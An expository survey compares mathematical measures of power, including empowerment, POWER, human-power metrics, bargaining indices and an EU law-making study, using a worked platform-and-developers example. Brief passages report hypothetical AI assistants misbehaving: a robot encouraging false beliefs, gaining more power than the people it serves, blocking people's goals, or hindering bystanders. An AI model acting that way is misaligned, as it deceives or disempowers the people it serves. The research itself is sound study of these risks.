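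For an agent in state s, the definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in the starting state, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from there.

The normalisation subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, so it does not reflect the agent's control over the future. It also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ because total reward can grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the first step, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and the multiplication brings this back to 1. POWER is thus a kind of average reward per step, and it stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

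Suppose the traveller can reach any of n towns in one step and stay there for good. The modeller does not know which town she likes, so gives each an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The traveller will go to the town with the highest reward and collect it at every later step. The normalising factor cancels the effect of discounting, which leaves the expected value of the largest of n random draws. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ. The expected maximum is therefore 1 minus the area under xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

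A dead end thus scores 1/2, two lasting outcomes score 2/3 and nine score 9/10. This formula holds only if the outcomes are lasting. Turner and colleagues also calculate the score of an agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state but cannot remain there. It scores less than 2/3 because, even when the second state is better, the agent can be there only every other step.

The formula can make structural power hard to detect. If a new rule closes 50 of 100 lasting outcomes, POWER falls only from 0.990 to 0.980, while empowerment falls by a whole bit. POWER drops sharply when someone with two options loses one, but barely changes when a rule restricts someone who has many. The small drop in the example may fairly reflect how much the loss matters to a person who doesn't mind which outcomes remain, but it understates what the rule-maker did.

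The scores also depend on which goals the modeller thinks likely. For example, if the only possible goal is to stay in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

Both measures use a transition function that does not change while the agent acts, so the rules are fixed. For empowerment, the researcher also chooses a fixed number of steps to look ahead. The discount rate in POWER has a similar effect because it makes distant rewards count for less. Neither measure includes other decision-makers. The other passengers, the driver and the railway company are all part of the transition probabilities, much like the weather.

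If the company closes a line, a researcher can measure the loss by calculating the traveller's score before and after. The traveller's score does not indicate who caused the loss, and the company's own score may not change. The mathematics allows a researcher to model the company as an agent whose states include timetables and whose actions include rewriting them. Its meta-power would then count among its options. But each possible timetable would be a separate outcome, so the company's empowerment would depend heavily on how finely the researcher distinguished between timetables.

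### Several agents at once

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), a LessWrong post by Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, was a first step towards modelling other people as decision-makers. In the games it describes, each player has a goal that the others may not know, and all players choose their actions independently. A strategy specifies, for each goal a player might have, the action the player will choose or the probability of each action. A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get, averaged over these goals, if everyone else keeps their current strategies.

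The paper's example is a team project. Under its definition, your POWER depends on what your colleagues are actually doing. It is as high as it can be if they do whatever you ask, and very low if they break your laptop. Most teams fall somewhere in between.

On the definition that Turner and Stavrianos adopted, a player surrounded by helpful people scores highly even if a single opponent could stop it from achieving its goals. Turner had first considered defining power as the ability to get one's way even when everyone else tries their hardest to prevent it, but decided that this wasn't quite right. That definition is closer to Brian Barry's idea that an actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome.

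Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. They proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and equals c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because each player's best possible reward is at least as large as the reward that player expects. The expected rewards add up to c, so the best possible ones add up to at least c. The two sums are equal only if every player is already doing as well as possible, as in a Nash equilibrium.

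For example, two people each show one side of a coin. The first wins a prize of 1 if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time. But the second could win every time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win more than half the time by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum falls to 1.

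Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of the post, found it odd that total power should be greater when everybody plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would be misleading, and that the ordinary intuition about power was wrong here. Turner's position follows from the definition, but in the coin game the sum counted the same prize twice, which shows why nobody should treat the sum as the amount of power in a society.

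midco and TurnTrout conjecture more broadly that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. They have proved this only for limiting cases, and Strange's examples suggest caution, because the holder of structural power often gives people options they didn't have before. A reader who posted as Pattern made a similar point. In life, as opposed to a game, a new idea can create new moves, and Pattern's example was the invention of futures. Trading in futures was also Strange's first example of structural power.

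Turner pointed out another gap. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This power comes from committing first, so that the other player has to respond. Turner regarded it as outside the scope of the definition, which holds the other player's strategy fixed. A company that publishes its terms and waits for customers to adapt is in much the same position as the driver without a steering wheel.

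Even so, fixing strategies lets a researcher change one player's strategy, recalculate another player's POWER and take the difference. This difference is a cross-effect, the change that one agent's choice makes in another agent's measured options. It includes unintended effects, so it can detect nonintentional power, which neither player's score can do alone.

### Counting the goals people can reach

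Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure other people's options for a practical purpose. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to act so as to increase the power of the people around it without having to guess what those people want. A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might wish to reach. For each possible goal g, they estimate the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if it were their goal. The person's power in bits is

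W = log₂ of the sum over goals of V(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. A person who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. A choice between two certain outcomes therefore gives one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes gives zero bits with ζ = 2, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

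Because the measure rewards reliability, a person's score can rise without any increase in their influence. A person whose actions have no effect on the outcome scores −2 bits if four outcomes are equally likely, but zero if one outcome is certain. A dominant firm could therefore raise its customers' scores just by making what happens to them more predictable.

The robot assumes that each person has fixed beliefs, including social norms, about how others will behave. It also assumes that people act partly from habit, which norms also shape, and partly by weighing their options imperfectly. They expect the robot to do the worst that its commitments allow. The robot then estimates how likely each person actually is to succeed, given its own policy and its own view of what others will do, averaged over the goals those others might have. Someone who misjudges how others will behave can therefore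 have less power than they think.

Norms are an input to this model. In the shipping trade, every lawyer would expect others to write contracts in English, and the Seoul firm would be less likely to reach many of its goals than the London firm. The scores would show who gains and who loses from a convention that nobody controls. However, they would also count the London firm's advantage as extra bits of power. Guzzini distinguished power from governance to prevent this confusion.

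Unlike empowerment, this metric allows for the fact that people choose imperfectly. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot using their metric would stop adding options at some point, because people start to choose badly when they have too many.

They also report several ways their robot might misbehave. If people would achieve more by believing something false about one another, the robot might encourage the false belief. A robot that did research and shared all its findings might still gain more power than the people it was helping, because some findings would be useful only to the robot. Strange would have recognised this problem, since control of knowledge was one of her four structures. A metric of human power alone does not detect the robot's larger gain, because the people's score also goes up.

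*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) gives the metric a firmer basis by listing seven conditions for combining a person's chances of reaching different goals into one number. For instance, adding an unreachable goal must not change the number, and power over two unrelated matters must add up. Heitzig and Potham prove that only a formula of the 2025 type, the logarithm of a sum of these chances each raised to a power, satisfies all seven. In both papers, a goal that takes longer to reach counts for less. The metric is never lower than empowerment if people choose perfectly, ζ is 1 and each final outcome is a separate goal. It can be lower when people make mistakes.

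The calculation treats other people more simply than before. The modeller describes how people behave given their goals, and the calculation averages over the goals that everyone else might have. People cannot observe the robot's plans, so they do not respond to them, but they can respond to what it has already done. One of the seven conditions, neutrality, requires that only the chances of reaching goals matter, not which goals they are. The hats and the careers therefore still count the same, unless the modeller divides careers into more goals than hats.

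Both papers also combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least. In the 2025 version, taking away someone's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has such a choice. This weighting is a judgement about fairness, not a measurement. It matters here because a total can rise while a new framework leaves some people with nothing.

### Influence over a decision

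Influence measures started with voting. The Penrose index, also known as the Banzhaf index, gives the probability that a voter's ballot decides the result if everyone votes yes or no by coin toss. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that such indices leave out what the voters want and who has the right to make proposals.

Steunenberg and colleagues tried to repair this in 1999 by rating players on how close the outcome was, on average, to what they wanted. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, object that this measures success rather than power. They imagine a group of boys who vote on their leader's proposals for the afternoon. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. He gets what he wants more often than the boys who can vote because his tastes resemble his brother's, which is luck in Barry's terms, yet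 the 1999 index would rate him as more powerful than they are.

Napel and Widgrén instead compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if a player had acted differently or wanted something different. In their preference-based version, a player's power is the rate at which the outcome changes as that player's ideal outcome changes. If three people choose a point on a line by majority vote, the result is the ideal point of the person in the middle. A small change in that ideal point shifts the result by the same amount, so the middle person's power is 1 and the other two have none.

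Control of an agenda shows up clearly in Napel and Widgrén's measure of power. In another of their examples, a policy is a number between 0 and 1, and the current policy is 0. An agenda setter, who has no vote and does not threaten anyone, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters, four of whom must accept. The decisive voter has the second-lowest ideal point and will accept anything up to twice that number, because anything higher would be worse for that voter than the current policy. The setter gets exactly what it wants unless that exceeds this limit. If all ideal points are random, the setter's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15.

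### Replacing one player's preferences

A measure based on small changes in a player's preferences can miss that player's influence altogether. Görlach and Motz give an example in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (2024). Two players bargain over a number. The first wants 1, the second wants 2, and without agreement they get 2.5. The second player will accept 1.5 but nothing lower, so the first offers 1.5. The offer would be the same if the first player wanted 1.1 instead of 1, so Napel and Widgrén's measure would assign that player no power, even though the player's offer moved the outcome from 2.5 to 1.5.

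Görlach and Motz therefore replace a player's preferences entirely with those of another player. They chose their formula by setting five conditions:

- **Null players:** a player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- **Local dictators:** a player has a power of 1 if, given what the others actually want, the outcome is always the one that would follow if everyone shared that player's preferences.
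- **Compound games:** if chance decides which of several games people play, a player's power is the weighted average of their power in each, provided that full agreement would bring the player the same payoffs in all of them.
- **Proportionality:** a player has more power if a smaller change in preferences produces the same effect.
- **Irrelevant extensions:** adding hypothetical preferences that no player actually has makes no difference.

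They prove that only one formula meets all five. Let v be the expected utility of player n, always judged by what n really wants. Then n's power is the average, over the different preferences m of the other players, of

[v(actual game) − v(n adopts m)] ÷ [v(everyone shares n's preferences) − v(everyone adopts m)]

The numerator is what n would lose if n started to want what m wants. The denominator is what n would lose from the same change if n were a local dictator. In the example with the two numbers, each player has a power of 0.5.

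The formula can give a player negative power. In one example game, a player's stubbornness in later bargaining drives the others to an early deal that is worse for the stubborn player, and the formula gives that player a power of −0.25. Averages of the measure also reproduce the older voting indices under suitable assumptions about how preferences vary.

Görlach and Motz apply it to a committee that sends bills to a legislature. If the committee must send a bill and the legislators can amend it freely, the middle legislator always gets the result he or she prefers, and the committee has a power of 0. If the legislators can only accept or reject the bill, the committee's power rises to between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on the size of the legislature. A committee that can withhold a bill but cannot prevent amendments has a power of between 0.22 and 0.24.

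Empowerment would also distinguish the first two cases, because under free amendment every bill the committee could send ends in the same law. Both kinds of measure can detect control of an agenda when the model includes the rules that confer it, but they would not show who chose those rules unless the researcher added an earlier stage in which someone chooses them.

### The European Union's institutions

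Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, applied an earlier version of the measure to 1,016 proposals for European Union laws between 2009 and 2019. The Commission, the Union's executive, introduces a proposal, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which consists of national ministers, must then agree on it. The 2023 formula differs from the 2024 one in that it shifts a player's preferences to those of the most opposed player and counts the effect on everyone's utility, so the numbers below are not results of the later formula.

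They placed each institution on a line from less to more European integration and estimated its position from which proposals it accepted, amended or rejected. They then recalculated the results under different assumptions. The first four rows use estimates for 2009 to 2014.

| Scenario | Commission | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules, estimated positions | 0.040 | 0.362 | 0.058 |
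| Parliament and Council exchange positions | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.355 |
| Commission must propose laws in every area and cannot withdraw them | 0.038 | 0.363 | 0.581 |
| Older consultation procedure, with no veto for Parliament | 0.077 | −0.005 | 0.925 |
| Actual rules, random positions | 0.205 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

The first row makes Parliament look more dominant than it is, because it measures the Commission and the Council separately. The two want similar things and each can block a law. If one changed its mind, the other would still block the law, so each looks weak alone. When Görlach and Motz treated them as a single player, its power was 0.631, well above Parliament's. Barry's investors similarly had power as a group that none of them had individually.

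Such a number depends on the institutions' opinions as well as the rules, so it should not be read as a property of an institution. The rules in the second row are the same as in the first, but most of Parliament's power has passed to the Council because the two have swapped opinions. When positions are random, the rules alone give the three institutions nearly equal power. The estimates also depend on a model that reduces European politics to one dimension. They are most useful for comparing procedures, such as those with and without a veto for Parliament, which had practically no influence without one.

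### Effects that do not depend on preferences

Influence measures can register effects that nobody intended. If the Bundesbank had cared less about German inflation in 1992, it would have set lower interest rates, and the pound would have been under less pressure. The outcome depended on what the Bundesbank wanted, even though it was not trying to affect the pound.

These measures are zero when the outcome would be the same whatever the player wanted. Görlach and Motz describe a game in which one player receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the second player proposes how to divide it and keeps everything. The first player expects 90 per cent of the cake but has a power of 0, because that player's wishes make no difference. The London law firm would also score 0, since the convention of writing contracts in English does not depend on what the firm wants. This is the right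 answer for anyone who agrees with Guzzini and Barry, but the measure also does not capture the firm's gain or the Seoul firm's loss.

Other zeros are harder to accept. A company that wrote a technical standard ten years ago and can no longer change it would score 0 because its present preferences have no effect, although its decision still affects everyone. A bank whose computers fail would also score 0, since the failure does not depend on what the bank wants.

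The 2024 formula also misses some effects on other people, because it measures effects in the player's own utility. Suppose a firm alone decides a file format but cares only about a price that others set. If it adopted its customers' preferences, it would choose a different format. The change might matter enormously to them, but the firm would lose nothing by its own standards, so the formula gives its power as 0. The 2023 formula, which counted everyone's utility, would have detected the effect. The omission is a serious problem for the study of structural power, because people who set terms for others are often indifferent to details that those others cannot avoid.

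De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, criticises Görlach and Motz's measure for leaving the researcher to decide which alternative preferences are relevant. Görlach and Motz call their own definition of this set "intentionally vague". The criticism is only partly fair, because their condition on irrelevant extensions means that the final formula uses only the preferences of the actual players. The researcher mainly decides who counts as a player. For example, if a model of a standard left out the people who had to use it, the measure would never test what would happen if the standard's author had those people's preferences.

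De Luca proposes a fixed set of alternative attitudes. In each, a player gives a positive or negative weight to every player's payoff, including their own, so the set covers every mixture of selfishness, generosity and spite. One player's power over another is the change in the second player's payoff when the first switches from trying only to help the second to trying only to harm them, relative to the change if everyone made that switch together. A general version averages this over all the attitudes the remaining players might have.

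This would register the firm that controls the file format, because it measures the effect on the customer. It still leaves some discretion, since treating every attitude as equally likely is a choice, and few people are as ready to harm strangers as to help themselves. The company with the unchangeable standard would still score 0, because it can no longer change what it wrote, whatever its attitude.

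## A worked example: a platform sets the terms for developers

A small case makes these measures easier to compare. The case is fictional, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

A platform sells software that independent developers write. It has two possible business actions, advertising at home or advertising abroad. Under open terms, a developer can launch one of four products: a game, a map, a music player or a payment app. Under closed terms, the platform bans the music player and the payment app because they compete with its own, which leaves the developer with the game and the map.

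Every action always works, and all parties can observe the results of what they do. Salge and colleagues show that under these conditions, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can reach.

### Fixed terms

If a modeller takes the terms as given, the platform can reach two outcomes and so has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The developer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits under open terms and 1 bit under closed terms. POWER gives the same ranking. With lasting outcomes and uniform random rewards, an agent that can reach n outcomes has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is 0.667 for the platform and, for the developer, 0.8 under open terms and 0.667 under closed terms.

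So the platform never scores higher than the developer. Their scores are equal at best, when the platform has banned half of the developer's products. The arithmetic is right, because the developer has at least as many options as the platform, but neither score reflects that the platform wrote the terms.

### Terms as an action

If the platform can choose the terms as well as where to advertise, it has four distinct pairs of actions, so its empowerment rises to 2 bits and its POWER to 0.8. It ties with the developer under open terms and leads by one bit of empowerment under closed terms.

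This is an improvement, but the new score is poor evidence of structural power. A platform that could not change the terms but could advertise in any one of four regions would also have 2 bits. The difference between the two platforms shows up in the developer's options. Changing the terms from open to closed reduces the developer's options from 2 bits to 1, so the platform that sets the terms has a cross-effect of 1 bit, while the platform that only chooses a region has a cross-effect of zero.

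Extending empowerment to several agents does not automatically supply this second number. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent a channel from its own actions to its own future and treat other agents' actions as interference. The platform's decisions could therefore disturb the developer's channel, but the platform's score would not include the disturbance. Shah and colleagues say that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but leave this for future work. Their method already has most of what this would require, because their "altruistic" agent picks the action that leaves another agent with the most empowerment. To do so, it has to calculate cross-effects by comparing the other agent's score after each of its own possible actions.

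*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines a cross-effect for AI assistants whose help for one user gets in a bystander's way. One example is an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. The assistant need not know or intend this. The paper measures the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant and again under the actual assistant, and calls the loss "bystander disempowerment".

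The modeller has to choose the reference, and in the platform example that choice can reverse the answer. Compared with open terms, closed terms reduce the developer's options by 1 bit. Compared with a coin toss between the two, with the result announced in advance, they reduce them by only half a bit, because the developer would have 1.5 bits on average. Compared with a world without the platform, in which the developer could sell nothing but the game, closed terms add 1 bit. Strange allowed for this when she said that the holder of structural power may extend other people's options as well as reduce them.

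Whether the platform has harmed the developer depends on the reference. We can measure how far the platform could move the developer without a reference, by taking the distance between the best and worst terms the platform could set. That distance is 1 bit whichever terms apply today, and it is closer to what Strange meant by power than harm is.

Yang and colleagues also depart from the original definition of empowerment by calculating the score from the bystander's actual pattern of behaviour instead of the best possible one. A developer who was always going to make the game would therefore score zero under either set of terms, and the ban on the other products would not affect the score. This may be acceptable in a study of harm, but it is a drawback in a study of power, because the ban would matter as soon as the developer had a different idea.

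### A thousand developers

Suppose 1,000 developers use the platform and the same terms apply to all of them. The platform still has only four pairs of actions, so it still has 2 bits, and would have no more even if it watched every product the developers launched. The cross-effects, however, now add up to 1,000 bits. If the developers choose independently, closed terms cut the number of possible product combinations from 4¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

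The platform's own score would rise if it set terms for each developer separately. It could divide the developers between open and closed terms in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways and advertise in either of two places, which comes to 1,001 bits. The most it could take from the developers would still be 1,000 bits. A platform that deals with developers one at a time therefore scores far higher on empowerment than one that governs them all with a single rule. As a measure of structural power, this is nearly backwards, because a general rule that everyone must work within is the kind of thing Strange had in mind.

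Influence measures do not reflect the number of developers either. Suppose the platform prefers closed terms, every developer prefers open ones, and the platform decides alone. If the platform came to prefer open terms, the terms would become open, just as they would if everyone preferred them. Görlach and Motz's formula therefore gives the platform a power of 1 over the terms, whether there is one developer or many.

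Adding up bits does count heads, but it ignores how the losses fall. If the platform left 500 developers alone and allowed the other 500 only the game, each of the unlucky ones would lose 2 bits, and the total would again be 1,000. Heitzig and Potham designed their population score to separate such cases. If I is a person's power in bits, the score is

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

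where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, closed terms for everybody double the sum from 250 to 500, so P falls by 1 bit. The uneven version raises the sum to 625, and P falls by 1.32 bits. But P would also fall by exactly 1 bit if closed terms applied to ten developers and there were only ten. The formula does not show how far a platform's decisions reach, so a researcher who wants to know that should report the number of people affected and the loss to each.

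### A charge instead of a ban

A platform can also leave all four products available but take 0.5 in every period from a developer who sells anything except the game. The developer can still reach four outcomes, so empowerment stays at 2 bits.

To see what happens to value, let U₁ be the value of the game to the developer and U₂, U₃ and U₄ the values of the other three before the charge. All four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The developer picks the best product after the charge, which is worth

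M = max(U₁, U₂ − 0.5, U₃ − 0.5, U₄ − 0.5)

The game is worth at most x with probability x. A charged product is worth at most x with probability x + 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, and with probability 1 for x above 0.5. The probability that M is at most x is therefore x(x + 0.5)³ for x between 0 and 0.5, and x for x between 0.5 and 1.

As before, the expected maximum is 1 minus the area under this curve. Writing y for x + 0.5, the first part of the area is

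∫ (y − 0.5)y³ dy from 0.5 to 1 = 0.19375 − 0.11719 = 0.0766

The second part is the area under x between 0.5 and 1, which is 0.375. The expected value of M is 1 − 0.0766 − 0.375 = 0.548.

| Terms | Empowerment | Expected best value |
|---|---|---|
| Four products, no charge | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| Two products, no charge | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Four products, 0.5 charge on three | 2 bits | 0.548 |
| One product, no charge | 0 bits | 0.500 |

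The charge hurts the developer more than the ban does, but only the ban lowers the option count. The charge leaves the developer little better off than someone who can make only the game. Even a charge of about 0.21 on the three products would hurt the developer as much as banning two of them.

Each developer also loses more on average (0.252) than the platform collects per developer (0.133), because nearly half of the developers avoid the charge by making the game when they would otherwise have made something else.

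POWER reflects the charge only if the modeller subtracts it from the rewards. With the original uniform rewards for the four outcomes, Turner and colleagues' formula would still give 0.8. The charge lowers Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power only if some goals include keeping the money, because a developer whose goal is to launch the map can still be certain of doing so.

This is the third way Strange thought structural power could work, by weighting a choice without removing any options. In the model, each product is the developer's best choice a quarter of the time without the charge. The charge raises the game's share to 73 per cent, although the platform has not told anyone to make games.

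A bonus would have the same effect on what developers make. Suppose the platform drops the charge and instead pays 0.5 to anyone who sells the game. The differences in value between the products are the same as under the charge, so 73 per cent of developers again choose the game. But the expected best value rises to 1.048, well above the original 0.8. The bonus works like the bicycle promised to the boy. On a measure of value, the charge is a loss for the developer and the bonus is a gain, although both change developers' choices by the same amount. Empowerment is 2 bits in both cases.

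A researcher can detect the steering by measuring what developers actually choose. Across developers with random tastes, the uncertainty about which product a developer will launch falls from 2 bits to 1.26, whether the platform uses the charge or the bonus. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) distinguishes the influence a person could have from the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into the world, and proves that the second can never exceed the first. In the platform example, the gap between them is 0.74 bits. This gap is only a clue to steering, because a change in fashion alone could make most developers choose games.

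The gap between the number of options an agent has and their value can be much larger than this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot assistant can either let the person pursue the goals or block the goals and connect a board of seven switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but cannot reach any of the goals. If the assistant lets the person pursue the goals, the person can be sure of reaching any of the four, but has only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the board. A platform could do something similar by banning every product that developers wanted to make while giving them a large choice of colours for their shop pages.

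### A protocol that nobody imposed

The next case has no platform. A thousand developers all use the same protocol, a set of rules by which their programs exchange data, and nobody imposed it. Each developer's payoff equals the share of developers who use the same protocol as they do, so each now gets 1. Any developer can switch to a rival protocol, but one who switched alone would get 0.001.

Each developer has two actions and therefore 1 bit of empowerment, even though one of the two options is almost worthless. The score would be the same if the developers were evenly split between the two protocols, or if nobody else used either one.

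POWER does better if the modeller uses the version for several players and makes rewards depend on the share of developers using the protocol. A developer's best attainable value is then 1 when everyone uses the protocol and about 0.5 when only half do. The difference shows how much developers gain from the convention, but POWER counts that gain as each developer's own power, even though none of them could save the protocol if the rest left.

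Suppose also that the protocol suits 100 of the developers less well, and they must spend 0.3 on conversion to use it. They get 0.7 while the other 900 get 1, but they still do not switch, because 0.7 is far better than 0.001. The 900 therefore have higher scores than the 100. This correctly reflects who benefits more from the arrangement, but treating it as a difference in power would be the benefit fallacy.

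Cross-effects fail differently, because their sum over all agents does not measure the amount of power in the system. A developer who leaves lowers the share of each of the other 999 from 1 to 0.999, a total loss of 0.999. Adding up these totals for all 1,000 developers gives 999, about four times the 252 that they lose altogether to the platform's charge. Yet nobody controls the protocol, and no developer can do more than a tiny amount of damage to any other. Cross-effects are still informative when a researcher reports them for one agent at a time.

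Görlach and Motz's formula cannot be applied to the original protocol because it assumes a conflict of interest, in which each player would do better if everyone shared that player's preferences than if everyone adopted those of some other player. Developers who all want the same thing do not meet this condition. The 100 developers with conversion costs create a conflict, but the modeller must then specify which protocol would win if preferences changed. If the protocol that most developers prefer wins, no single developer's change of preference alters the result, so every developer has a power of 0. That agrees with Guzzini, who would call the protocol's effects governance. However, a reader could not tell from these scores that 100 developers bear the costs of a convention that suits the others.

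A researcher can recover this by changing the convention in the model while holding every developer's preferences fixed. If everyone used the rival protocol, and it imposed the conversion cost on the 900 instead, the 100 would each gain 0.3 and the 900 would each lose 0.3. The calculation resembles a cross-effect, but the researcher attributes the result to the protocol rather than to any agent.

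### What each measure registers

The table puts Guzzini's three questions to each measure, using the results above.

| Measure | Does it count an ability to change the rules? | Does it register effects on others, whatever the intention? | Does it show who gains from rules nobody controls, without calling the gain power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Only if the terms are an action: 1 bit becomes 2 | No: the platform has 2 bits with one developer or 1,000 | No: 1 bit however many share the protocol |
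| POWER | Only if the terms are an action: 0.667 becomes 0.8 | The developer's score falls, but the cause does not show | It shows the gain, but as the winner's power |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | Only if the terms are an action: 1 bit becomes 2 | The developer's score falls after a ban, but the cause does not show | It shows the gain if goals depend on the protocol, but as the winner's power |
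| Cross-effect | Yes, if the terms are an action: 1 bit per developer | Yes: 1,000 bits in all | No: it shows only what one developer's departure would do |
| Görlach and Motz's influence measure | Yes, if the terms are an action and the platform cares about them: a power of 1 | Only if they depend on the player's preferences and matter to that player | No: every developer has a power of 0 |

Cross-effects work best for a platform, and no measure in the table handles the protocol properly. Every row of the first column includes the condition "if the terms are an action", and a defender of the ordinary measures would start with that condition.

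### Choosing the game as a move in a larger game

A game theorist could say that the fixed-terms scores are not a fair test because they leave out the platform's choice of terms. A correct model would include that choice as a move in a larger game. The usual measures would then apply to the larger game, and structural power would need no separate mathematics.

This is mathematically correct, and the example relied on it when the platform's score rose from 1 bit to 2. It does not help with scale, since the platform still scores 2 bits for governing 1,000 people in the larger game. It also requires the modeller to settle several things before measuring anything.

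The number of bits depends on the list of rules that the platform could have chosen. If it can set its charge at any whole percentage from 0 to 100, it has 101 possible charges and two places to advertise, which gives 202 outcomes, or 7.7 bits. If it can set the charge in tenths of a percentage point, it has about 11 bits. The extra 3.3 bits make almost no difference to anyone who pays the charge. Cross-effects are less sensitive to this choice, because adding steps between the best and worst terms does not increase the distance between them.

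The modeller must also decide whether somebody chose the rules. Görlach and Motz's condition on compound games covers the case where chance picks the game. If a coin toss decided between open and closed terms, developers would face closed terms half the time and nobody would have power over the terms. Developers might not notice any difference between this and a platform that changed its mind at random. The two cases differ in whether the terms would have been different if somebody had wanted them to be, and a record of past terms may not be enough to determine that.

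The loss also depends on where else developers could go. If a rival shop sells music players, closed terms leave a developer with three products instead of two, and the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.415. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), an essay on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, describes globalisation as many political struggles in which states, businesses and others shape one another's exit options. The outcomes help determine how much structural power businesses have in a given sector. On this view, the numbers four, three and two in the example would result from earlier struggles over such things as whether a program written for one shop may run in another.

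Including those contests makes the game larger again. Suppose a regulator can forbid closed terms, and the platform will impose them if allowed. The regulator's decision moves each developer by 1 bit, so its total cross-effect is 1,000 bits. The platform's total is also 1,000 bits as long as the regulator permits closed terms. Both totals are correct even though only 1,000 bits are at stake, because either the regulator or the platform could have kept the terms open. If the modeller leaves out the regulator, the platform appears to hold this power alone. A legislature may have given the regulator its authority, and the platform may have lobbied the legislature.

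Each added stage is reasonable, and the mathematics does not determine where to stop. A researcher could stop at the rules that nobody in the study could change during the period studied. Identifying those rules requires evidence about who tried to change them and what happened.

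## Experiments and simulations in which someone sets the rules

In an experiment, the researcher writes the rules, so nobody has to work out afterwards who could have changed them. The researcher can also put similar groups under different rules and compare the results, which historians can rarely do.

### An agenda for a flying club

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) recounts that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly and were to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

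With a few hundred fleets to choose from, somebody had to decide which questions the members would vote on and in what order. A smaller, invented case shows why the order can matter. Suppose three equal groups of members are choosing among a small, a mixed and a large fleet:

- Group 1 prefers small to mixed and mixed to large.
- Group 2 prefers mixed to large and large to small.
- Group 3 prefers large to small and small to mixed.

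One majority prefers a small fleet to a mixed one, another prefers mixed to large, and a third prefers large to small. If the club votes on small against mixed and then puts the winner against large, it gets the large fleet. If it starts with mixed against large, it gets the small fleet, and if it starts with large against small, it gets the mixed one. Whoever chooses the order can get any of the three fleets without casting a vote.

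This assumes that members always vote for the fleet they like better. Members who look ahead will sometimes vote against the fleet they prefer because it would lose the next round. In this example, looking ahead changes which order leads to which fleet, but the order still decides the result. The agenda setter would lose this power if a majority preferred one fleet to each of the others, because that fleet would win every vote it was in, whatever the order.

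The club's decision was weak evidence by itself, because the club met only once and nobody knows what it would have chosen with another agenda. Levine and Plott therefore tested agenda influence in the laboratory. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

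### Equal numbers of partners, unequal shares

Sociologists who study exchange networks vary who may trade with whom. Suppose five people, A to E, sit in a line and can trade only with their neighbours. Each pair that reaches a deal divides a fixed sum, and nobody may make more than one deal per round.

B, C and D have two possible partners each, so a count of partners gives all three the same score of 1 bit. But five people can make at most two deals, and only three pairs of deals are possible: A with B and C with D, A with B and D with E, or B with C and D with E. B and D trade in all three cases, while A, C and E are each left out of one. The person left out has an incentive to offer B or D better terms next time, so B and D can demand larger shares. C is in a weaker position despite having the same score, because B and D can each easily trade with someone else.

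In 1983, Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published laboratory results for a five-person network whose most profitable links formed a line. The person in the middle earned less than either neighbour.

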